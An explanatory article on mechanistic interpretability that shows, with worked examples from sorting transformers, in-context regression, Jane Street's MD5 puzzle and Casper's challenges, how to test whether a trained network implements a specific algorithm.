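# How to tell whether a trained neural network has implemented a known algorithm

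## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program made mostly of arithmetic. It multiplies its input by stored numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this over one or more layers until it produces an output. A training procedure sets the stored numbers automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A network can learn to sort lists or find the largest of several numbers without the people who trained it knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the network's procedure from its stored numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

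Tasks like sorting have textbook algorithms, so one can ask whether a network trained on such a task has learned one of them. An algorithmic hypothesis is a claim that a network computes its output through named intermediate steps, each at a stated place in the network. The hypothesis is right to the extent that it describes the network's mechanism, which is the chain of internal computations that actually produces the output.

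### Function and algorithm

The function a network computes is its pairing of inputs with outputs, such as [8, 3, 5] with [3, 5, 8]. The algorithm is the series of steps that turns an input into its output. The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure that solves it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies Marr's three levels to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

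Selection and counting are two ways to sort [8, 3, 5]. Selection repeatedly picks the smallest remaining number. It picks 3, which leaves [8, 5], then 5, then 8. Counting finds how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number, which is two for 8, none for 3 and one for 5. Each count is that number's position in the sorted list, numbered from 0, so the algorithm can place each number directly.

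Both return [3, 5, 8], and they agree on every other list without repeats, so testing on such lists cannot tell them apart. Their intermediate results differ, since only selection forms the shortened list [8, 5] and only counting computes the numbers 2, 0 and 1. Their outputs can also differ when a list has repeats. On [5, 3, 5], selection gives [3, 5, 5], while the plain counting rule sends both 5s to place 1 and leaves place 2 empty. Adding a tiny amount to each number according to its position breaks the tie, and the outputs agree again.

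Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately built networks that perform the same task by different procedures. The task was to decide whether a sequence of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures, four that sort the sequence and check it and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 networks scored above 96%. Sun and Toneva then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a linear formula converts the internal states of one network into those of another. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting procedures. The experiment shows that one function can have several mechanisms, but because the networks were built to follow set procedures, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces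 each mechanism.

### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers it stores, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 has the activation 1×8 − 1×3 = 5 when it receives 8 and 3, and −5 when it receives 3 and 8.

Many networks pass such sums through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This is enough to compare two numbers, because b + ReLU(a − b) always equals the larger of a and b. If a = 8 and b = 3, it gives 3 + 5 = 8, and if a = 3 and b = 8, it gives 8 + 0 = 8.

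A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short list of activations that it updates at each step. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes recurrent networks trained on the second argmax task: output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their equations are

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \mathrm{logits} = W^{oh}h_n,$$

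where $x_t$ is the number read at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, which starts at zero, and the $W$s are tables of weights. A logit is the score the network gives to one possible output, and the output with the highest logit wins.

For sequences of two numbers, ARC gives weights simple enough to work through by hand. Each new number enters the first hidden unit with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. Each unit also receives its own previous activation with weight −1 and the other unit's with weight +1. On the input (5, 3), the state is (5, 0) after the first number. After the second, the first unit holds ReLU(−5 + 0 + 3) = 0 and the second holds ReLU(5 − 0 − 3) = 2. The logit for the first position is the first unit minus the second, or −2, and the logit for the second position is the reverse, +2. The network therefore outputs the second position, where the 3 is. On (3, 5), the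 final state is (2, 0) and the network outputs the first position. The final state encodes both which number is larger and by how much.

A transformer processes all positions of its input together. It turns each token (one item of the input, here a number) into a vector, the token's embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions, and a final table of weights, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into logits. A one-layer transformer has one round of attention. Full transformers also contain layers of ReLU-like units, but the simplest transformers used for study omit them.

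An attention head computes a score for each position, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the input is [8, 3, 5] and each token's score happens to equal its value. The exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 148, so the shares are about 0.947, 0.006 and 0.047. The head then adds up what each position contributes, in proportion to its share. If each token contributes 10 to its own logit and nothing to the others, the logits are about 9.5 for 8, 0.1 for 3 and 0.5 for 5. The output is 8, so this head finds the maximum.

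Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study the two stages apart. Multiplying the relevant weights together gives two tables, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, these are

$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U.$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and the other four matrices belong to the head. The first table is the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"). Its entry in row q and column k is the attention score from a position holding token q to a position holding token k, apart from a fixed scaling factor. The second table is the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"). Its entries are the amounts that attending to each token adds to the logit of each output token. In the example above, every entry in column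 k of the QK table is k, and the OV table has 10s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations for such a network, which also include terms for position and a direct path, $W_E W_U$, by which the last token affects the logits without passing through the head.

With a different QK table, the same head can sort a list. Suppose the row for token 3 gives token 5 a score of 6, token 8 a score of 3, and token 3 a score of 0. When the last token is 3, about 95% of the attention goes to 5, and the OV circuit copies 5, the next number in the sorted list, to the output. Urdshals and Urdshals trained transformers on strings such as [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8], where SEP marks the end of the unsorted part. They describe roughly this pattern, which amounts to selection carried out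 one output at a time.

A transformer can also sort by counting. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's layers. One operation marks, for each position, which other positions satisfy a condition, and another counts the marks. If the condition is "smaller than this number", the counts for [8, 3, 5] are 2, 0 and 1. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiled a sorting program of this kind into transformer weights. The resulting network uses one attention layer and one layer of ReLU units to find each number's place, then a second attention layer to move the numbers there.

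Such tables are practical to read only when the vocabulary is small. The list-sorting transformer has a vocabulary of 52 tokens, so each table has 2,704 entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that for a language model with about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

### What "implements" requires

A network that sorts [8, 3, 5] by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one must have internal states that correspond to the counts 2, 0 and 1, and changing those states must change the output as it would in the algorithm. If we swap the counts for 8 and 5 and leave everything else alone, the network should output [3, 8, 5], the same wrong answer the algorithm would give. If the network instead sorts by selection, repeatedly picking the next smallest number, then changing its record of the last number picked from 3 to 5 should make the next output 8.

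*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of implementation on this idea, using causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. The paper also discusses three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The exchanged counts illustrate the third condition, because the state for 8 now indicates that one number is smaller than 8 when two are, and the output is wrong in the corresponding way.

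Two common tools bear on the first two conditions. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. An ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. Neither is conclusive alone. A probe can succeed on a state that plays no part in producing the output, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) observes. An ablation tests for a causal effect, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. ARC's two-unit network illustrates the distinction. On the input (5, 3), setting the second hidden unit to zero leaves both logits at 0, so the unit is causally relevant. But the ablation would have the same effect if the unit held 1, to mark that the first number is larger, instead of 2, the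 difference between the numbers. Hu and colleagues add that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for an ablated one, so a small effect is also hard to interpret.

The state in question need not be a single unit. If one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither alone gives a, but half their sum does. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network whose individual units did not line up with the proposed algorithm until the researchers rotated the activation space, a similar change of coordinates. Some limit on such transformations seems necessary, because if arbitrarily complicated ones were allowed, almost any network that solves a task would count as implementing any algorithm that solves it.

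*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) requires, at a minimum, that the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output with a small error rate, since agreement on every input is too much to ask in practice. Each step of the algorithm must also match the corresponding part of the network, and replacing that part with the step must almost always leave the output unchanged. The paper applies these requirements to runs of consecutive steps as well as to single steps, because errors accumulate. In the worst case, ten steps that are each right 99% of the time would all be right together only 90% of the time.

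If a network can make some errors and still count as implementing an algorithm, more than one algorithm can fit it. A network that sorts all but a few lists correctly approximately implements a sorting algorithm, but strictly it is an exact implementation of an odder algorithm with the exceptions built in. Geiger and colleagues raise this problem and suggest reasons to prefer the plain algorithm, chiefly that it is simpler and may better predict what the network does on new inputs. That preference seems right for most purposes, but it means that whether a network implements an algorithm is partly a judgement about which description explains more.

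### Grades of evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two research groups studied the same task and reached contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same network. A plausible explanation is therefore not enough, and it helps to sort evidence by the strength of the claims it can support. At each level, evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself justify a stronger one. For example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that evidence of a correlation does not justify a claim about what an intervention would do.

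Matching outputs are the weakest grade. They support a claim about the function, on the kinds of input tested.

The next kind of evidence is readable weights, where the QK and OV tables, or their counterparts in another kind of network, show the pattern that the algorithm needs. This is evidence about the inside of the network, but a table read alone can mislead. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a zero entry simply because another head already performs that function.

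An intervention succeeds if changing an internal state produces the output that the algorithm predicts. According to Joshi and colleagues, success supports a claim about the effects of such changes under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the mechanism found is the only one, or that the result holds for unfamiliar inputs.

A proved bound is a theorem that the network's accuracy over a whole set of inputs is at least some figure. It can be proved without understanding how the network works. For example, a network that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves its accuracy without revealing anything about its mechanism. Gross and colleagues therefore look for compact proofs, which use an explanation of the mechanism to avoid checking every input. The explanation can then be measured by how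 much checking it saves and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

The most demanding grade is a full account of performance. ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the network's accuracy from its weights without averaging over sampled inputs. ARC then counts the remaining surprise in bits, including each unexplained fact that had to be checked, such as whether a weight is positive or negative, and any gap between the estimate and the real accuracy. The account is full when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Checking every case separately can meet that standard in a tiny network but not in a deep one, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

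## Stating the claim and testing it on inputs and outputs

"It learned to sort" is a claim about the function a network computes, and any network that sorts its test lists correctly satisfies it. A hypothesis about the algorithm must be more specific to be testable. It should specify the procedure and the inputs it covers, and be compared with at least one other procedure that would do the job about as well. Researchers can then look for separating inputs, on which the procedures give different outputs or make different kinds of mistake. This is usually the easiest place to start because it requires no access to weights or activations.

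### Rival procedures for sorting

Suppose a network receives a list of whole numbers from 0 to 50 and outputs the sorted list one number at a time. All its training lists had four numbers. It might use selection or counting, both described earlier, or one of two further procedures. In pseudocode, the four are:

```
SELECTION
  until the list is empty:
    output the smallest number and remove one copy of it

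COUNTING
  for each number v in the list:
    put v in place (how many numbers in the list are smaller than v)

WEIGHTED SELECTION
  last = -1
  while the list contains a value above last:
    for each such value v:  score(v) = (copies of v) * e^(-v)
    output the v with the highest score, and set last = v

LOOKUP
  find the training list that differs least from this one
  output the sorted form of that training list
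```

Weighted selection models an attention head whose score falls by 1 for each unit increase in value. Softmax then gives a position with value v a share proportional to e^(−v), and the shares of repeated numbers add together. Lookup represents memorisation.

| Input | Selection | Counting | Weighted selection | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie: [30, 6, 5, 20] | 5, 6, 20, 30 | 5, 6, 20, 30 | 5, 6, 20, 30, but 5 beats 6 by only 73% to 27% | Possibly a neighbour, such as 5, 7, 20, 30 |
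| Duplicates: [6, 5, 6, 6] | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 first, all three 6s in the next place, two places empty | 6, then nothing | Possibly a neighbour, such as 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| Large gap: [40, 5, 40, 40] | 5, 40, 40, 40 | 5 first, all three 40s in the next place, two places empty | 5, 40, then nothing | Possibly a neighbour, such as 5, 39, 40, 40 |
| Longer list: ten different numbers | Correct | Correct | Correct, with at least 63% of the attention on the right number | Only four numbers |
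| Unseen value: [37, 5, 20, 45], with 37 absent from training | 5, 20, 37, 45 | 5, 20, 37, 45 | 5, 20, 37, 45 | 36 or 38 in place of 37 |

Selection, counting and weighted selection agree on every list without repeats, which is about 89% of random four-number lists in this range. Counting and weighted selection both fail on every list with a repeat, so each would score about 89% on a random test set. We can still distinguish them by comparing their wrong outputs. On [6, 5, 6, 6], counting still puts 5 first, but weighted selection starts with 6 because three copies of 6 together outweigh one 5. On [40, 5, 40, 40], the gap between the values is wide enough that weighted selection also starts with 5. A network that started with 6 on the first list and 5 on the second would be hard to explain as counting.

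The hypothesis should state its rule for ties in advance. If counting fails on duplicates, one can always add the tie-break described earlier, but the repaired procedure then gives the same output as selection on every list, so no test of outputs can distinguish them.

The last two rows need care too. The pseudocode works for any number and any length, but a transformer doesn't learn a useful embedding for a number absent from its training data, and often doesn't learn one for positions beyond the training lengths. It would therefore probably mishandle 37, whatever procedure it follows on other inputs. That failure would refute the claim that the network sorts all numbers from 0 to 50 by selection, but not the same claim restricted to the numbers in the training lists.

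Tests on inputs and outputs can rule out a procedure over a stated range. Repeating them on networks trained on different data can also show which abilities depend on that data. The tests can't confirm a procedure, because behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism (a later section gives the proofs).

### Do transformers run gradient descent on their prompts?

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the standard experiment, each prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers that follow a hidden linear rule, y = w·x, with a new w for every prompt. The network must predict the answer for one more input.

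Statisticians solve this problem by least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. One can compute it directly with a formula or approach it in steps. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a little in the direction that reduces the error. Newton's method, in the version at issue here, repeatedly improves an estimate M of a matrix inverse that the formula needs:

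$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(Sw_k - X^\top y), \qquad M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k, \quad w_k = M_kX^\top y.$$

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their answers, S is $X^\top X$, and η is the step size. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), for which the right w is 2. Then S = 1 + 4 = 5 and $X^\top y$ = 2 + 8 = 10. With η = 0.1, gradient descent goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the error each time. Newton's method, started from M = 0.1, gives 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Its error, as a fraction of the right answer, goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, squaring each time. Gradient descent needs eight steps to get as close as Newton's method does in three updates.

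The early evidence came from matching predictions. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported a transformer trained on problems with 20 input numbers. Least squares reaches zero error with 20 examples, while the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. A second network, whose training prompts used only 10,000 different rules, did about as well, although the best of those rules would have given an error of around 0.5 on a new prompt. This separating test is strong evidence that the network wasn't looking up a stored rule.

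Gradient descent became the leading hypothesis because attention can carry it out so naturally. Starting from w = 0, one step gives η times the sum of the $y_ix_i$, so the prediction for a new input q is

$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot q).$$

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes this kind of sum, with $x_i\cdot q$ as the score and $y_i$ as the contribution. In the example above, with q = 3, it gives 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, the same prediction as with w = 1. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2022 that each layer of a transformer performs one such gradient step. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can compute a gradient step in a fixed number of layers. It also found that trained transformers' predictions were close to those of gradient descent, exact least squares or ridge regression (least squares with a penalty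 on large weights), depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

Neither result establishes that a trained transformer runs gradient descent. The theorem shows only what some setting of the weights could do. The match in predictions is weak evidence because all these methods converge to nearly the same answer and are hard to tell apart when they are close to it.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared a transformer's progress across layers with the progress of gradient descent and Newton's method across steps. They trained a separate readout on each layer of a 12-layer transformer to get that layer's predictions. For each layer, they then found how many gradient steps, and how many Newton updates, produced errors most like that layer's across a prompt. From layer 3 to layer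 9, each layer matched about three more Newton updates than the one before, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially.

They also tested prompts on which gradient descent and Newton's method behave very differently. Gradient descent converges much more slowly when the example inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. On prompts where the variance was 100 times greater in half the directions, it needed 2,000 steps to converge, while Newton's method needed 21 updates. The 12-layer transformer performed about as well as Newton's method, which makes it very hard to defend the claim that this network runs ordinary gradient descent at one step per layer.

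The case for Newton's method specifically is weaker. Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, another fast method, followed the layers in a similar way, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton updates in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer transformer built that way would run only 4 updates, but the trained network matched 21, so it does not use the construction in the proof.

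Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, later trained transformers on noiseless problems, where an iterative method can keep improving until it reaches the limits of computer arithmetic. The transformers stopped improving at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times worse than gradient descent achieves, and going from 32 to 64 layers barely helped. The team then made the answers in the prompt ten times larger than in training. Gradient descent started from zero, Newton's method and least squares would all make their predictions exactly ten times larger, which multiplies the squared error by 100. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. This rules out all three as exact descriptions of the network beyond its training range, though it could still implement a rough version of one of them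 within that range. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to multiplication, because they prove that a single layer of softmax attention cannot exactly square a number.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the distribution of the prompts. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argued that the gradient-descent account does not hold for language models trained on ordinary text.

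The evidence for this account is strongest for very simple networks. *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) reviews proofs that the weights with the lowest training loss perform one gradient step, sometimes with a fixed rescaling, when the network is a single layer of linear attention and the inputs are suitably random. The paper extends the result to some data in which each item depends on the one before. For larger networks, the list of candidate algorithms keeps growing. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites work that finds rescaled gradient descent, Newton-type methods and ridge regression in different kinds of transformer.

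Hagiwara wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent implementations that theorists have constructed (*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*). Hagiwara's two-layer network learned to use the direct formula for fitting a straight line. The first layer subtracts the averages, the second computes the variance and covariance, and layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides a vector by its spread, performs the division. The setting favoured this result, because the training targets were the least-squares answers themselves. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), an earlier paper on nearly the same design, adds that two layers may be too few for gradient descent to compete.

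The evidence therefore indicates that a single linear-attention layer performs a gradient step under the conditions of the proofs. It also indicates that deep softmax transformers converge like a second-order method on prompts that resemble their training data, but that no standard algorithm describes them well on prompts far from that data.

### A network that nearly always outputs 0

In the regression experiments, the outputs vary with the input. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle where they almost never do. The trading firm Jane Street published a complete network, including its weights, that takes a piece of text and outputs a number. The number is 0 for "vegetable dog" and for nearly anything else one might type. Based on behaviour alone, the obvious hypothesis is that the network implements a one-line program that returns 0.

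The network actually computes MD5, a hash function that turns any text into a 16-byte value and is hard to reverse. The network outputs 1 only if that value matches one stored in its weights. A random text has roughly a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of matching, so no feasible amount of random sampling would expose the mistake.

The student whose solution Jane Street recounts, Alex, began with the weights. They were all whole numbers, a sign that someone had designed the network by hand. Its last two layers compare each byte v with a stored byte x by computing

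$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1),$$

which is 1 if v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, leaving 1 only if every byte matches. Alex also noticed that the layer widths followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function. He fed the network some text, computed several common hashes of the same text separately, and compared them with the activations just before the end. MD5 matched and the others did not. The method was still to pit rivals against each other on chosen inputs, but he had to look for the difference inside the network, because the output was 0 in every case.

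Even then, the claim "it computes MD5" had to be limited to text of at most 32 characters. Alex found that the network gets the hash wrong for longer text because it stores the length incorrectly. The designers had not intended this and learned of it from him.

### A rule the network did not learn

A network can also score well on a task without having learned the rule that defines it. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two challenges that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set in 2023. In each, entrants received a trained network and had to find the program that had produced its training labels. One network classified images of handwritten digits, and the hidden rule labeled each image by whether its distance from a particular reference image was medium. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn recovered both the rule and the network's mechanism. Another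 entrant found the rule just by trying inputs, helped by a hint that showed the reference image.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. The hidden program keeps a running total z, starting from 0:

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z < −3.
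5. The label is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

For (9, 100), the total is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the label is 1. For (4, 100), the total is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the label is 0. On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, the square roots produce curved boundaries and the remainders produce irregular stripes.

The transformer labelled 98.6% of the pairs correctly after training on half of them. Even so, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, concluded that it had learned the shapes on the grid "by heart" and none of the equations. In their account, it looks up two stored numbers for x and two for y, and outputs 1 if two sums both pass a threshold:

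$$a[x] + b[y] > s \quad\text{and}\quad c[x] + d[y] > t.$$

With each attention head's shares fixed at their averages, this rule agrees with the full network on 91.5% of pairs. The rule is a kind of program, but it relies on four tables of stored numbers and computes no squares, roots or remainders. The solvers argued that nobody could recover the original program from the weights because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and took it as evidence that networks may often interpolate between training examples in cases where researchers hope to find a program.

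The network's errors fit that reading fairly well. They cluster along the curved boundaries, which would not be especially hard for a network that computed the formula. The stripes depend only on x, so separate stored entries for each x could easily capture them, but a curve requires the entries for x and y to fit together. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Casper lists the errors at the curves as an unsolved part of the challenge.

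Within months, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* (2023) offered a rival account. It treats each value of x as a row of the grid and argues that the network learns a colouring rule for each row, such as "0 up to some cut-off, then 1". The sum of four hand-picked units, out of 1,024, reproduces 98.7% of the network's labels. The post also argues that attention plays a role, though Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had largely dismissed it as noise. Fixing all eight heads at their averages leaves 92.9% of the labels unchanged, while fixing only six leaves 98.9% unchanged.

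The two accounts may overlap, since a network could learn a rule for each row and still find the cut-offs by interpolation. The match from the four units shows that they are enough to reproduce most of the labels, but the full network has 1,020 other units and may not rely on those four in the same way.

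## Reading a sorting procedure from a transformer's weights

The transformer in Casper's challenge had learned tables of stored numbers rather than a formula. A small transformer trained to sort lists is an easier case, because its weights correspond fairly closely to a short procedure. Callum McDougall set one such network as a puzzle in October 2023, and Urdshals and Urdshals later trained many variants of it to find out what affects the solution they learn.

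The network has one layer, two attention heads and no ReLU units. Its input is ten different whole numbers from 0 to 50 in random order, then SEP, then the part of the sorted list it has already produced. Its output is the next number.

### From two tables to a procedure

Each head h has its own QK table, $W^h_{QK}$, and its own OV table, $W^h_{OV}$, which come from the same matrix products as before. The embedding gives each of the 52 tokens 96 numbers, and the head's matrices shrink these to 48 before the rest of the product expands them to 52 columns. If the current token is q, the logit for an output t is roughly

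$$\sum_h \sum_k a^h_{q,k}\, W^h_{OV}[k,t], \qquad a^h_{q,k} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(W^h_{QK}[q,k]/\sqrt{48}\right),$$

where k runs over the tokens in the input so far. The formula is approximate because it leaves out layer normalisation and the direct path from the last token to the logits.

In a heat map of the QK table, the highest scores form a band just above the diagonal, and scores fall to the right of the band. Row 14, for example, has its highest score at 15, a slightly lower one at 16, a much lower one at 48, and a low score at 14 itself. The OV table has large positive entries on its diagonal, so attending to 15 raises the logit for 15. Together, the tables suggest that the model attends to the smallest listed number larger than the current one and copies it. At SEP, where there is no current number, it appears to attend to the smallest number in the list.

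*measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, an earlier post from the Urdshals project, gives the example list [14, 47, 15, 6, 27, 41, 8, 16, 4, 48]. The procedure sorts it as follows:

| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | (all ten are candidates) | 4 | – |
| 4 | 6, 8, 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 8, 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48 | 8 | 2 |
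| 8 | 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48 | 14 | 6 |
| 14 | 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48 | 15 | 1 |
| 15 | 16, 27, 41, 47, 48 | 16 | 1 |
| 16 | 27, 41, 47, 48 | 27 | 11 |
| 27 | 41, 47, 48 | 41 | 14 |
| 41 | 47, 48 | 47 | 6 |
| 47 | 48 | 48 | 1 |

Numbers the network has already output stay in the input, but they get little attention because none of them is larger than the current number. The Max-of-K transformer, covered in a later section, outputs the largest of K numbers and needs only one step of this kind.

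### What the size of the training set rules out

Urdshals and Urdshals trained the network on 150,000 lists, and it did as well on new lists as on those. A table of memorised lists would almost never contain a new one, because there are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten different numbers from 0 to 50, and the training lists cover at most one possible set in 85,000. The nearest memorised list would seldom help either, because only about one new list in 200 shares nine or more of its numbers with any training list, and a single different number makes the output wrong.

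This rules out memorising whole lists, but not memorising on a smaller scale. Any two numbers occur together in about 5,300 training lists, so the network could learn a separate order of preference among the other 50 for each current number, with no rule connecting the rows of the QK table. Counting would also work on lists the network had never seen.

The weights help to decide between these possibilities. Counting requires attention to many numbers at once, but the QK table concentrates attention on a few numbers just above the current one. This pattern also repeats from row to row. For sorting, only the difference between two numbers should matter, so the score from 14 to 16 should resemble the score from 30 to 32. *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* measures how closely the tables follow this symmetry and finds that the symmetry increases through most of training.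 However, a network can have 51 similar rows without representing the size of any number, a possibility the next section discusses.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The two heads carry out the procedure together, and neither follows it over the whole range of numbers. In McDougall's network, one head handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. Their networks learned to sort within about a hundred training steps, while both heads still copied overlapping ranges. The heads divided the range between them only later, and the local learning coefficient fell at the same time. This coefficient measures complexity by how much the weights can change before performance suffers, so Urdshals and Urdshals regard the split as a simpler solution than the overlap.

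Sorting doesn't require the split. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) had already trained a one-head transformer that attends to larger numbers and gives more weight to closer ones. They found that this pattern was clearest with one head and that models with more heads used more complex algorithms.

A more serious problem arises when three numbers are close together, such as 14, 15 and 16 in the example. When the current number is 14, the head often attends more to 16 than to 15. Plain copying would then output 16. The network usually still outputs 15, because the OV table also raises the logits of numbers slightly smaller than the attended one and lowers those of numbers slightly larger.

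Suppose that 15 gets 45% of the attention and 16 gets 55%. Let attending to a number add 10 to its own logit, add 4 to the logit of the number just below it, and subtract 4 from the logit of the number just above it. Then

$$\mathrm{logit}(15) = 0.45\times10 + 0.55\times4 = 6.7, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(16) = 0.55\times10 - 0.45\times4 = 3.7.$$

With these made-up entries, 15 gets the highest score as long as it receives more than 30% of the attention, but it would need more than half without the corrections.

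The output here is correct even though the step "attend to the smallest larger number" has failed. Attention seems to collect a few candidates just above the current number, and the OV circuit seems to favour the smallest of them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in larger sorting transformers, which have two attention layers and layers of ReLU-like units. In some of these networks, only the first attention layer matters. It gives noticeable attention to 3.6 numbers on average, and the largest share sometimes goes to the wrong one. The paper suggests that later parts of the network choose among the candidates.

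McDougall's network makes outright errors on lists with large gaps between one number and the next, and the QK tables in Urdshals and Urdshals's baseline network make the reason fairly clear. They divided the tables into regions according to which block of numbers the current number and the next one fall in. Regions beside the diagonal handle small gaps, and those far from it handle large ones. The loss in the table below is the training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right number. The slope is how much the score falls for each unit increase in the candidate.

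| Region | Position in QK table | Share of predictions | Mean loss | Equivalent probability | Slope (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beside diagonal | 3.3% | 0.039 | 96% | 8.2 |
| 3 | Beside diagonal | 28.0% | 0.037 | 96% | 3.6 |
| 6 | Beside diagonal | 10.7% | 0.022 | 98% | 7.4 |
| 7 | Beside diagonal | 27.0% | 0.031 | 97% | 4.3 |
| 9 | Beside diagonal | 30.1% | 0.033 | 97% | 2.6 |
| 2 | Far from diagonal | 0.25% | 0.58 | 56% | 3.6 |
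| 5 | Far from diagonal | 0.24% | 0.30 | 74% | −3.3 |
| 8 | Far from diagonal | 0.41% | 0.62 | 54% | 0.04 |

The three distant regions account for 0.9% of predictions and about 13% of the total loss. In region 5 the slope is negative, so larger candidates score higher than smaller ones, the opposite of what the procedure needs. In region 8 all candidates score nearly the same. A ninth region, which never occurred in the data, also has a negative slope. Such mistakes add little to the training loss because large gaps are rare. In a random list of this kind, only about one gap in 200 is 20 or more.

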